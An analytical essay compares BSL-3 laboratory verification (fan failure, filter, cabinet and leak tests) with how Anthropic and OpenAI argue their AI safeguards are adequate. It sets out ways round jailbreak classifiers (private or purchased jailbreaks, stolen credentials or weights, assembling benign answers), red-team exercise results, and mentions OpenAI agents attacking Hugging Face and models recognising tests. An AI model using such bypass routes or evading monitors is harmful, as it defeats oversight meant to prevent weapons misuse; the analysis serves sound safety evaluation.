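The test still has gaps. The policy gives no number for "brief" or "weak". The smoke test takes place during a repeat of the failure, so it cannot show what the air did the first time, and fans do not always slow down the same way twice. A cautious tester would run the repeat several times. The door also stays closed throughout, although a real fan failure could happen while somebody is walking through it.

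The Federal Select Agent Program's own documents do not quite agree either. Its inspection checklist says the verification must provide evidence that the system prevents airflow reversals into non-containment areas "or positive pressurization events". A strict inspector could take this to mean that any positive pressure reading is a fault. The checklist gives hallways as an example of where such events matter, which suggests an interpretation closer to the policy's, but the wording is ambiguous enough to cause disagreement.

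The policy's stated effective date is August 2011, so some version of it was probably in force when Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis looked for a complete test method in 2012 and found none. Their finding is consistent with the policy, which specifies which failures to stage and what result is acceptable but lets the laboratory choose the instruments, their positions and the length of the observation. The Federal Select Agent Program's answers to common questions add that the laboratory must monitor and record the pressure or airflow during these tests "by some means".

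### A worked example of a fan failure

In the invented university laboratory, testers switch off the working exhaust fan and let the spare take over. They record the pressure in the main room relative to the anteroom, and in the anteroom relative to the corridor. A negative figure means air should be flowing inwards. The gauges are accurate to within 1 pascal.

| Seconds after the fan stops | Main room relative to anteroom (pascals) | Anteroom relative to corridor (pascals) |
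|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | −5 | −10 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −8 |
| 5 | +0.4 | −8 |
| 6 | −1 | −8 |
| 10 | −7 | −10 |
| 30 | −12 | −12 |

The gauge shows positive pressure in the main room for about two seconds. The peak of 0.6 pascals is smaller than the gauge's possible error, so the true pressure may never have risen above zero. The testers switch the fan off again, this time holding a smoke stick at the base of the closed laboratory door. The smoke flows under the door into the main room, slows, stops for about a second, and then flows inwards again. The laboratory passes because no air has come out.

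Suppose instead that the smoke had drifted out into the anteroom for two seconds, while smoke at the outer door kept moving inwards from the corridor. The laboratory would still pass under the federal policy, because the air stayed inside the boundary, but it would fail the stricter criterion. If smoke had moved outwards at both doors, it would be sensible to fail the laboratory, change the fan controls and test again. The university might argue that air from the main room had no time to cross the anteroom, but the policy requires documents that demonstrate this, and smoke in the corridor is poor evidence for it.

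The recording interval matters as much as the gauge. If the building automation system had saved one reading a minute, it would have recorded −12 at the start and end of that minute and missed the excursion. Debra Sharpe, a biosafety consultant, told Tradeline that laboratories commonly set their systems to record too rarely to prove to the CDC that the air never reversed.

### The eleven facility checks

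The failure tests check the ventilation under stress. The laboratory must also complete a separate list of checks on its condition in ordinary use, before opening and at least once a year after that. The Federal Select Agent Program's training slides, *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023), explain how to carry out each item.

1. The airflow gauge agrees with the airflow that staff observe. It is enough to watch the gauge before and after someone opens the door.
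2. Air moves into the laboratory. Staff can confirm this with smoke at the same time.
3. The decontamination systems work correctly.
4. The building automation system's programmed alarms work. The program also encourages laboratories to keep the system's data from failures and drills.
5. All alarms work to specification, including those for fire, airflow and security.
6. Any high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters in the ventilation system have passed their yearly certification.
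7. The exhaust fan motors have had a check and routine maintenance, which typically covers bearings, belts and lubrication.
8. The room has no unsealed penetrations, cracks or breaks.
9. Every biological safety cabinet has passed its yearly certification.
10. The seals on centrifuges, and the seals and gloves on fully enclosed cabinets, are sound. A visual inspection is enough for the seals.
11. Emergency showers, eyewash stations and hands-free sinks run properly. Sinks and eyewash stations also have to stop promptly, or they can overfill the tanks that collect liquid waste.

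These checks vary widely in rigour, from a single glance to instrument measurements and a detailed report. The gauge check is among the weakest. The program recommends yearly calibration but does not require it, so a gauge that points in the right direction can pass even if its reading is wrong. Such an error would matter in the fan test above, where the result depended on a reading of less than 1 pascal.

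### Testing a filter

A HEPA filter is a dense mat of fibres that traps fine particles. Not every BSL-3 laboratory has one on its exhaust, which is why the list refers to filters "if present". To test one, a technician releases a mist of oil droplets, usually polyalphaolefin (PAO), into the air upstream of the filter and measures the concentration on both sides. The filter must stop at least 99.97 per cent of the mist.

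Suppose the technician in the invented laboratory brings the upstream air to 20 micrograms of oil per litre. The highest acceptable concentration downstream is 0.03 per cent of that:

20 × 0.0003 = 0.006 micrograms per litre

A downstream reading of 0.004 means 0.02 per cent got through, and the filter passes with an efficiency of 99.98 per cent. A reading of 0.009 means 0.045 per cent got through, and the filter fails.

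This test averages over the whole filter, so it can miss a small hole. If one thousandth of the air passes through a pinhole and emerges with 0.2 micrograms of oil per litre, while the rest emerges with 0.004, the mixed air contains about 0.0042 micrograms per litre, comfortably within the limit. Yet 1 per cent of the mist gets through at the pinhole, more than 30 times the overall allowance.

The technician therefore also does a scan test, moving a probe across the filter to look for local leaks. The test can find pinholes, leaks around the gasket, and poorly seated filters. The Federal Select Agent Program treats any value outside the stated acceptance criteria as a leak, and the laboratory must patch or replace the filter. The program refers laboratories to filter, cleanroom and cabinet industry standards for the scan limits.

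### Testing a safety cabinet

CDC's *BMBL 6 Appendix A* describes three classes of safety cabinet. Most laboratories use Class II, which has an open front. Air drawn in through the opening protects the worker, filtered air flowing down over the work surface protects the sample, and a filter on the exhaust protects everyone else. A Class III cabinet is a sealed box with built-in gloves.

Technicians certify Class II cabinets under NSF/ANSI 49, the US standard for their design, construction and field testing. They measure the inward and downward airflow and test the filters for leaks. They release smoke at the front opening to see whether any escapes towards the worker. They also test the alarms, including the one that sounds if somebody raises the glass front too far.

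Type B cabinets need an extra test because they depend on the building's exhaust. If that exhaust fails while the cabinet's own blower keeps running, the blower can push air out through the front. The technician therefore cuts the exhaust and checks that the blower shuts down within 15 seconds. This test resembles the room's fan failure test but, unlike that test, has a numerical limit.

A cabinet's certification sticker should come with the technician's report, which records the data from each test next to its acceptance criterion, so a reader can see whether the cabinet passed easily or narrowly.

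A certified cabinet can still perform badly in use. *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors* (2022) notes that draughts, people walking past and opening doors can all disturb the air at the front. A field test accounts for the cabinet's location, which a factory test of the design cannot. But if the technician is alone in a quiet room, the test gives little indication of how the cabinet performs when the laboratory is busy.

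It is hard to establish how often cabinets fail. The same paper suggests that many may be running below standard in places without trained engineers, but this is an inference from missing maintenance, not a count. *Performance evaluation of biological safety cabinets* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence on Class II cabinets in use in China as limited. It analyses 1,803 test records from 360 cabinets in Beijing, covering 2018 to 2023. Records on this scale are valuable, but a failure rate drawn from them would not transfer directly to an American laboratory, because the tests followed Chinese standards and included noise and lighting, which the Federal Select Agent Program lists as optional. Excessive noise is a nuisance and should not count the same as a leak.

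### Testing the decontamination systems

Pathogens can leave a laboratory in waste as well as in air, so laboratories treat contaminated waste before it leaves. They use autoclaves, which sterilise with steam, and treatment tanks for liquid waste. Some animal laboratories also have tissue digesters, which usually break down carcasses with chemicals.

The main evidence for these systems is the record of each cycle. The Federal Select Agent Program expects documents showing that, before anything left the system, every load reached the time and temperature that earlier validation tests had shown to kill the organisms. For a tissue digester, staff also check the concentration of the chemicals and confirm that the load weighs no more than the one used in the validation test.

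A temperature record shows how hot the chamber got, but the organisms may be in the middle of a tightly packed bag. Laboratories therefore place biological indicators, which are small samples of hardy microbes, inside the load. If the microbes are dead afterwards, the heat reached them. The program does not require an indicator in every cycle and lets each institution decide how often to use them, based on risk.

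The equipment's vents also need checking, because an autoclave or waste tank releases air that may have been in contact with the organism. Technicians test the vent filters every year, most commonly with a water intrusion test. They can also use the oil mist used to test room filters, but most manufacturers advise against it.

Laboratories need these checks as well as the airflow tests because inward airflow can't stop a pathogen from escaping through the drains. Foot-and-mouth disease appeared on British farms in August 2007, and investigators traced it to a high-containment laboratory's drainage system, which had been damaged and leaking for a long time, according to the Federal Register (2024).

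### Leaks in the room, and how many rooms pass

To check the room's surfaces, staff usually hold smoke near every pipe, cable, sprinkler and light fitting that passes through them, and look for cracks in the floors, ceilings and paint. They must also show that they can easily seal the ducts that carry air between rooms.

Although a BSL-3 laboratory draws air inwards, testers still look for small cracks, mainly because of fumigation. Staff usually shut off the ventilation before filling a room with decontaminating gas, so only the walls hold the gas in. Ziegler and Tremblay (2019), in *Boundary Integrity Testing of CL3 (BSL3) Biological Containment Laboratories*, consider escaping gas a greater concern than escaping microbes, because most work with microbes takes place inside cabinets.

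A smoke test shows where a room leaks but not how much, and the result depends on the skill of the person doing it. Ziegler and Tremblay found no numerical limit on leakage for an ordinary BSL-3 room in the BMBL's fifth edition or in the 2014 edition of Z9.14. They recommend using smoke or soap bubbles to find and repair the visible leaks, then measuring how much air still gets through at a fixed pressure.

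Existing limits vary widely. For a typical laboratory of 6.7 by 3.3 by 3 metres, at a pressure difference of 250 pascals, a German guideline allows a leak of about 3.8 litres a second. A US Department of Agriculture limit for containment greenhouses is equivalent to about 14.5 litres a second, and the limit that Merrick, the authors' engineering firm, usually specifies is equivalent to about 15.6. The two Australian limits mentioned earlier don't depend on room size and are 2.2 and 22.4 litres a second at this pressure.

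Ziegler and Tremblay also give some of the few published pass rates for these laboratories. In the tests they compiled from several countries, 55 per cent of rooms met the greenhouse limit and 59 per cent met Merrick's. They reanalysed Gordon McGurk's 2009 study of 18 Australian facilities, two of which were not structurally sound enough to test. Of the other 16, ten met the looser Australian limit and two met the stricter one.

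The figures show that rooms described as "sealed", without a number, can differ greatly in tightness. They don't show that four in ten BSL-3 laboratories are unsafe, because many of these rooms never had to meet the limits that the authors applied. The authors also recommended the greenhouse limit partly because it was "challenging, but at the same time achievable", so they took the pass rate into account when they chose it. The figures don't cover the fan and power tests either, and a leaky room can still hold its airflow during a fan failure.

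Engineers disagree about whether a tight room helps with the failure tests. Lovelace and Sharpe argue for a somewhat leaky one, because when the fans fall out of step in an airtight room, the air has nowhere to go and the pressure swings violently. For a given mismatch between supply and exhaust, halving the area of the openings roughly quadruples the pressure. Klengson, a practitioner, says in a separate Tradeline report on upgrading older laboratories that anyone who wants "any chance whatsoever of getting a zero flow reversal" has to close the leaks.

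Klengson and Lovelace disagree less than it sounds, because both would prefer a few known openings to many unknown cracks. Klengson wants to eliminate uncontrolled leaks and keep the openings that let air in at chosen points. Lovelace wants to know where the leaks are so that staff can seal them before fumigation, and suggests deliberate openings such as a gap under the door or an adjustable inlet in the wall.

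### From test results to first use

The biosafety officer needs the test results to write the working procedures for the university's laboratory. Consulting-Specifying Engineer points out that nobody can write complete procedures without knowing how the laboratory behaves. The pressure trace shows that airflow at the inner door is uncertain for about two seconds after a fan fails and takes up to 30 seconds to recover. The officer can therefore tell staff to stop work and close their containers when the exhaust alarm sounds, and to keep the door shut until the gauge returns to normal.

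A longer shutdown is harder to plan for. According to *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (2023), researchers do not fully understand how an unscheduled loss of ventilation affects containment. Staff eventually have to open the door to leave a room with no inward airflow, possibly just after the cabinets have lost their exhaust. The test can show that the room goes static, but the officer has to judge how long people should wait before leaving. Once staff have practised the officer's instructions, the university can bring in the bacterium.

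## How AI developers argue that their safeguards meet the standard

The Federal Select Agent Program decides which failures a BSL-3 laboratory must simulate, so the laboratory's verification file can consist mostly of test results. AI developers have no such list of required tests, so they choose their own and must explain why the combined results show that their safeguards meet the standard they declared. They make this argument in a safeguards report.

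### Separate reports on capability and safeguards

Anthropic's policy separates the capability report, which covers what a model can do, from the safeguards report, which covers the protection around it. OpenAI adopted the same division in April 2025 and notes the parallel with Anthropic in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework. Until then, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company had focused on capabilities reports, which it used to call the Preparedness Scorecard.

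Because the two arguments are separate, a company can finish its case for the safeguards before it determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic wrote its safeguards report to cover both models that have crossed the threshold and models for which it has not ruled this out.

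An OpenAI safeguards report should describe how severe harm could occur in a particular deployment and which safeguards address each route, detail how well those safeguards work, assess the remaining risk, and disclose any notable limitations in the information. OpenAI also lists claims that such a report might defend. The company could claim that a malicious user cannot extract dangerous help, that monitors will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. These claims need different evidence. For example, a red-team exercise can help test whether a user can extract help, but it provides little evidence about whether the company has vetted its customers properly.

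OpenAI has a separate set of claims for a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. It might claim, for instance, that the model cannot carry out the harmful task unaided, or that human and AI overseers would stop it. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls some of these claims "quite worrying" and again finds no clear level of assurance.

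One safeguards report can cover several releases. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing, unless a change such as releasing the model's weights makes the old report inapplicable. For models above the High threshold, it promises to publish information about the safeguards, possibly in summary, but does not promise to publish the report itself. Anthropic published its May 2025 ASL-3 report with redactions, so outsiders can follow its argument from premises to conclusion.

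### The threat model and the layers of protection

Anthropic developed its threat model, its account of who might do harm and how, with advice from the consulting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others. The argument built on it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person without expertise would need weeks or months to make and use one of these weapons, and would need substantial help from the model throughout, in the form of dozens of queries.
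2. The safeguards normally block such queries, so the person needs a jailbreak. It has to work on most of the questions in the domain, and the answers it produces have to stay detailed and correct.
3. Jailbreaks that do both are hard to find, and Anthropic can usually repair the weakness soon after learning of one.
4. The person is therefore unlikely to get help for long enough.

Anthropic acknowledges that both properties in step 2 are matters of degree. A jailbreak that works on only a third of the questions, or loses some of the detail, may still help an attacker.

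If someone asks Claude for a step in making a biological weapon, its harmlessness training, which ASL-2 already required, should lead it to refuse. Classifiers also examine the question and the answer in real time and can block either. If a jailbreak gets past these layers, the remaining ones can't take back the answer, but they can help Anthropic find out what happened. Slower classifiers search for jailbreaks afterwards, and can be more powerful than the real-time ones because no user is waiting for them. Contractors watch public forums and black markets, and outsiders can collect a bounty for reporting a universal jailbreak.

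Anthropic then has to repair the weakness. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but a fundamental flaw may need new defences that take weeks or months to build. Some customers with a legitimate need use the model without the real-time classifiers, and for them Anthropic relies on manual vetting, security requirements and monitoring.

### Seven criteria and the evidence for them

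The ASL-3 deployment standard has seven criteria. In an appendix, Anthropic lists evidence for each one, but the evidence is less closely tied to the criteria than a reader might expect.

| Criterion | What the public version contains |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling: the company has mapped the threats well enough | A summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth: later layers catch what earlier ones miss | A description of the layers |
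| Red teaming: realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help | Results from a challenge against earlier classifiers, and tests of the versions prepared for release |
| Rapid remediation: the company finds and repairs breaches promptly | An experiment in retraining the classifiers, and a response plan |
| Monitoring: the company specifies in advance what acceptable operation looks like | A list of things to watch |
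| Trusted users: other controls give equivalent assurance | A description of the vetting |
| Third-party environments: the protection also holds on partners' platforms | A statement that internal documents exist |

Anthropic reports substantial test results only for the red-teaming and remediation criteria. Under its policy, it should demonstrate that the alternative controls for trusted users are as good as the classifiers. It describes what it examines when it vets a customer, but gives no test results, such as how many impostors the vetting caught in a trial.

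Anthropic's remediation experiment tested a repair directly. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and divided them by date. It used language models to generate variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it can take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

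The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic can repair a weakness quickly once it has examples. Both sets of attacks came from the same exercise, so the later ones may have resembled the earlier ones more than an outsider's attack would. The criterion also requires the company to identify breaches promptly, but the experiment starts after the breaches have been identified. A laboratory test would have the same gap if it measured how quickly a spare fan starts once someone presses the switch, but not how long it takes to notice that the first fan has stopped.

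Anthropic says it redacted some material because it is proprietary, could help attackers, or comes from preliminary analyses. Publishing a full list of the routes to a weapon would clearly be harmful. But the whole argument depends on the threat model, and the redactions remove the material a biologist would need to dispute it. The gap on third-party environments is easier to fix, because Anthropic could say whether the same classifiers run on every partner's platform without helping anyone build a weapon.

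### Seven ways round the safeguards

To show that the safeguards are sufficient overall, Anthropic considers seven variants of the threat:

1. The attacker uses a public jailbreak, which anyone could find with a simple internet search. Anthropic considers this by far the most important variant and expects such jailbreaks to be rare and short-lived.
2. The attacker discovers a jailbreak and keeps it private. To benefit for long, the attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and hobbyists do.
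3. The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, perhaps on the black market. The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it, and the attacker would risk detection.
4. The attacker exploits an exemption, either by passing the vetting or by stealing an approved customer's credentials.
5. The attacker steals the model's weights. Anthropic relies here on its separate security standard, which it believes would stop the vast majority of attackers.
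6. Somebody else steals the weights and distributes an unguarded copy. Anthropic would expect to notice and try to shut it down.
7. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions and assembles the answers into something dangerous.

The list is useful because it gives critics something specific to challenge. A critic who thinks vetting is lax, for example, can challenge variant 4 directly.

The first three variants are in some tension. Anthropic expects few public jailbreaks partly because few people have a reason to look for them, since the classifiers cover a narrow range of topics and customers whose legitimate work they block can apply for an exemption. But for private jailbreaks, it relies on other people soon making the same discovery. If fewer people are searching, a private jailbreak is likely to stay private for longer.

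The bounty should make up some of the difference. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000, and Anthropic calculates that the top payment comes to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. Whether that is attractive enough depends on what a malicious buyer would pay. Anthropic recognises this and says it will look for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty.

Anthropic gives limited support for its answer on variant 7, in which an attacker seeks harmful help through benign questions. It considers this route unlikely because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but its tests are only partial evidence that they do. The classifiers blocked 64.6 per cent of the material from WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3 per cent from a test of virology skills. Anthropic did not expect to block everything, since the people who wrote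 those tests deliberately left out the most dangerous questions. Some of the material that got through was presumably innocent, but the figures don't measure how much an attacker could learn by combining it.

Anthropic also never adds the variants up. It calls variants 2 to 7 unlikely, one at a time, but an attacker needs only one of them to work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding over some period and that they were independent. The chance that at least one succeeded would be:

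1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, or about 26 per cent

If each variant had a 0.5 per cent chance, the total would be about 3 per cent. "Unlikely" could describe either figure. Even without the statistics for a numerical estimate, Anthropic could have explained in words how the variants' chances combine.

### Does an attacker need weeks of help?

Most of this reasoning depends on the attacker needing help for weeks. If a few hours of help were enough, a jailbreak that Anthropic fixed after five days would have been fixed too late to prevent harm.

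Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might use the model briefly to draw up a plan and then carry it out without the model, and says it has no confident view on how likely this is. It argues that someone who is going to spend months on a project anyway will benefit far more from continuing advice than from one short session, so it "provisionally" leaves brief interactions out of its main analysis.

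The reply shows only that long access is better for attackers, not that short access is too little to matter. Attackers may need expert help mostly at the start of a months-long project, and they can save the answers they receive.

Anthropic's own experiment makes the exclusion harder to accept. The company gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which scored about the same.

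Anthropic ran the trial to test whether that jailbreak degraded the model's answers, and concluded that it did. But novices in the trial also got measurable help from a model without safeguards within two days, which is less time than many of Anthropic's rapid repairs take. Someone with a better jailbreak might have produced a much better plan in that time.

Turning a plan into a weapon takes much more work. People who try to follow written protocols run into problems that the protocol doesn't mention, and this may be where a patient adviser helps most. The trial ended when the plans were written, so it did not measure how much that later help is worth. The safeguards also apply to short conversations, because the classifiers try to block a harmful question whether it is somebody's first or fortieth. But for brief access, Anthropic cannot use the second part of its argument, that it will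 repair the weakness before the attacker has finished.

The premise also depends on how capable the model is. A more capable model might give an attacker in one afternoon the help that Claude Opus 4 would have given over several weeks, even if the classifiers worked as well as before. Anthropic lists how long an attacker needs access among the assumptions it will keep reviewing. Based on the evidence in the report, I would trust this premise less than any of the others, and the report's headline forecast depends on it.

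### One day in five to ten

Over a year, the forecast by Anthropic of effective public jailbreaks on at most one day in five to ten comes to:

365 ÷ 10 ≈ 37 days, and 365 ÷ 5 = 73 days

The forecast allows for an effective public jailbreak on up to 37 to 73 days a year. Having a jailbreak only on those days would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs unbroken help for months, but one who needs a single weekend could wait for a jailbreak to appear.

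The number of days depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If jailbreaks lasted five days on average and none overlapped, 37 to 73 days would correspond to roughly 7 to 15 jailbreaks a year. If they lasted ten days on average, it would be about 4 to 7. A single flaw that took ten weeks to repair would use up 70 days. Anthropic says fundamental flaws can take weeks to months to repair.

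The company based the forecast on several observations, not on a count of days on an earlier system. Red-teamers had found very few such jailbreaks, the ones they found seemed to degrade the answers, and repairs were usually quick. Each observation supports the general direction of the forecast, but none is enough to derive the figure of a fifth or a tenth.

It is nevertheless the most checkable claim in the report, and the record needed to check it is fairly simple. For each public jailbreak that worked against a covered model, the record would give:

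- the date when it first appeared in public, even if Anthropic noticed it later;
- the date when a working repair reached every product that offered the model;
- the share of a fixed list of questions it unlocked, and how much detail the answers kept compared with an unguarded model's;
- the method and frequency of the searches that found it.

The record would also need to include any periods when the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions. Anthropic regards such periods as somewhat worse than a jailbreak in circulation. Counting each calendar day once, even if several jailbreaks were available that day, gives a total to compare with the forecast.

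A total of 150 days in a year would refute the claim, while 20, from thorough and frequent searches, would support it well. Zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that there were no jailbreaks or that nobody looked in the right places. Just as a laboratory can test its containment by switching off a fan, Anthropic could test its searches by quietly posting a jailbreak it had already repaired and timing how long its contractors took to report it.

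Anthropic commits to watching for public jailbreaks through its bounty programme and its contractors, so it should have most of the data needed for such a record. The May 2025 report contains no count of days for the released system, which had only just launched, and no promise to publish one later. Outsiders could search the same forums, but to judge whether a jailbreak was "highly effective" they would need dangerous questions and a model without safeguards to compare against, and they would probably need Anthropic's cooperation to get both.

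### Five steps from the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's institute for testing advanced AI published its own advice before Anthropic's report came out. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a process with five steps, and the institute supplies a template of questions to go with it. A developer should:

1. state what the safeguards have to achieve, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making;
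2. describe the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gather and document evidence that they work, with third parties either producing some of the evidence or assessing it;
4. plan regular reassessments;
5. decide whether all this is sufficient, and write down why.

Anthropic's report follows this pattern quite closely, stating a requirement and naming its assumptions unusually frankly. Its layers also fit the three kinds of safeguard that the AI Security Institute distinguishes. System safeguards, such as the classifiers, stop a person who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people away from the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as the bug bounty and the repair process, keep the other two working as attackers adapt. Two of Anthropic's seven variants involve the theft of models, which the institute's advice excludes.

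The reports differ most at the third and fifth steps. Third parties helped produce evidence by taking part in Anthropic's red teaming. The AI Security Institute also sees value in having relevant third parties critique the finished justification, and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. Anthropic published a redacted version, but the public text includes no outside reviewer's opinion of the full argument. Such a review would be especially valuable for the threat model, which the public can't examine.

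The five steps organise an argument but set no minimum strength for it. A developer could state a weak requirement, prove that it had met it, and complete every step. Z9.14, the laboratory ventilation standard, has much the same limitation. The institute's process would still help an outsider find the weak requirement, because the developer states it openly at the start.

### Risk reports and safety cases

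Anthropic has since changed the documents it relies on. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, is organised around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The roadmaps contain goals such as the red-teaming target described earlier. Risk Reports cover more than safeguards reports do. The August 2026 report, for instance, also records the capability threshold change mentioned earlier, so readers who only want to know whether the safeguards work have to pick out the relevant argument.

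OpenAI has moved towards safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the debate about applying them to advanced AI "nascent". By this definition, Anthropic's safeguards report was already close to a safety case for one kind of misuse, since it had a claim, a context, stated assumptions and evidence.

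OpenAI is applying the idea earlier, while a model is still in training. On 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

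OpenAI's concern is that the model itself might do something harmful during training. This requires different evidence from Anthropic's report, which asked whether a malicious user could get help from the model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend attacking the sandboxes, the closed environments where models train, with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps. They also recommend tamper-proof records of what agents did, and a monitoring system that can alert a person and pause a run automatically. The recommendation closest to an acceptance criterion is that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with set levels at which they would block the run.

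The guidelines also cover how the company decides. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with written dissents in which staff imagine how the run might go wrong. He thinks full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing risks, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it.

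His doubt about the guidelines seems justified. A list of good practices resembles the checklists that Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis found in 2012 more than it resembles an argument. A company could review its training data, secure its sandboxes and keep perfect records without ever explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The guidelines do call for an account of that risk, which is the part most likely to turn the list into an argument.

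By November, OpenAI was using the term "safety case" for something it already required. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can stop research jobs across the company. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. When the job asks a model for output, Control Room checks that the job still has permission to run. If a monitor orders a stop, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests fail.

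The stopping time is easy to test, much like the 15-second limit for a safety cabinet's blower. The quality of the safety cases is harder to test, because approval alone doesn't show that a case is sound. Six weeks earlier OpenAI had described a proper safety case as an aspiration, and now every one of these jobs needed one. The company may have improved its documents quickly, or it may use the term more loosely for routine research than for a major training run. A small experiment surely needs a shorter argument than a new flagship model.

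OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, extends the approach beyond training. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI emphasizes sandboxes during research. It tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely once staff start using it, then adds protection against misuse at scale when the model is released to the public. Laboratories are commissioned in similar phases, and a room that is ready for equipment tests is not yet ready for a pathogen. Staged reviews also suit AI better than a single check before release, since the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation.

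It is too early to say how these measures will work together, especially as OpenAI has also announced changes to the framework that established its safeguards reports. Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety cases programme, has since lost her job at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni, who were also dismissed. Transluce, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI has engaged to assess its work, is to receive safety case documents, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

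## What red-team results can and cannot show

Red-teamers have to find faults themselves, whereas a technician who switches off an exhaust fan already knows the fault and where to look for its effects. If red-teamers find nothing, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have given up too early or searched in the wrong places. A report of "no jailbreak found" therefore means little unless readers know how many people searched, for how long, and what would have counted as a success. Anthropic published much of this information for the two large exercises behind its ASL-3 safeguards report.

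### The invited exercise

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, ranging from professors and experienced red-teamers to motivated newcomers. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of those queries.

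The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The researchers had already put the questions to an unguarded model and listed the details its answers usually contained. A language model scored each participant's answers against that list, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The bounty rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

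No participant succeeded on all ten questions. Participants submitted 113 reports, nine of which contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant answered six questions across all their reports combined. Some harmful material got past the classifiers, but not consistently enough for a universal jailbreak.

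Requiring success on every question gives the hardest one a lot of weight. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest. With an easier set, someone might have passed every question. An attacker who can look up the hardest step in a library also doesn't need the model's help with it. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered. They avoided hazardous information in their own ten questions, which is sensible when strangers are taking part but limits how closely the questions can match a real project.

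Some conditions helped the participants. Anthropic told them how the system worked, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. A novice building a weapon would have nobody to grade the answers. Other conditions helped the defence. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. And because an answer needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's to earn payment, participants had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

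One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to an installation mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) after a classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it, because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a test of the classifier, but a user would still have received the text, so the protection actually in place failed. A laboratory's containment would fail in the same way if air leaked around the frame of a perfect filter.

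### What 3,000 hours without a success rule out

Anthropic estimated the participants' effort from usage logs and calibrated the estimate against self-reported hours, paying people $50 per report. The best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious summary. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that all these figures may be too high if participants overstated their hours.

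Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3000*r*). Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

e^(−3000*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) ÷ 3000 ≈ 0.001

If testers found no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours, the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence. This uses the rule of three, which sets the limit at roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* hours with no events. With the best estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit falls to about one per 1,570 hours. If the faulty installation counts as one success, the limit for 3,000 hours rises to about 1.6 per 1,000 hours.

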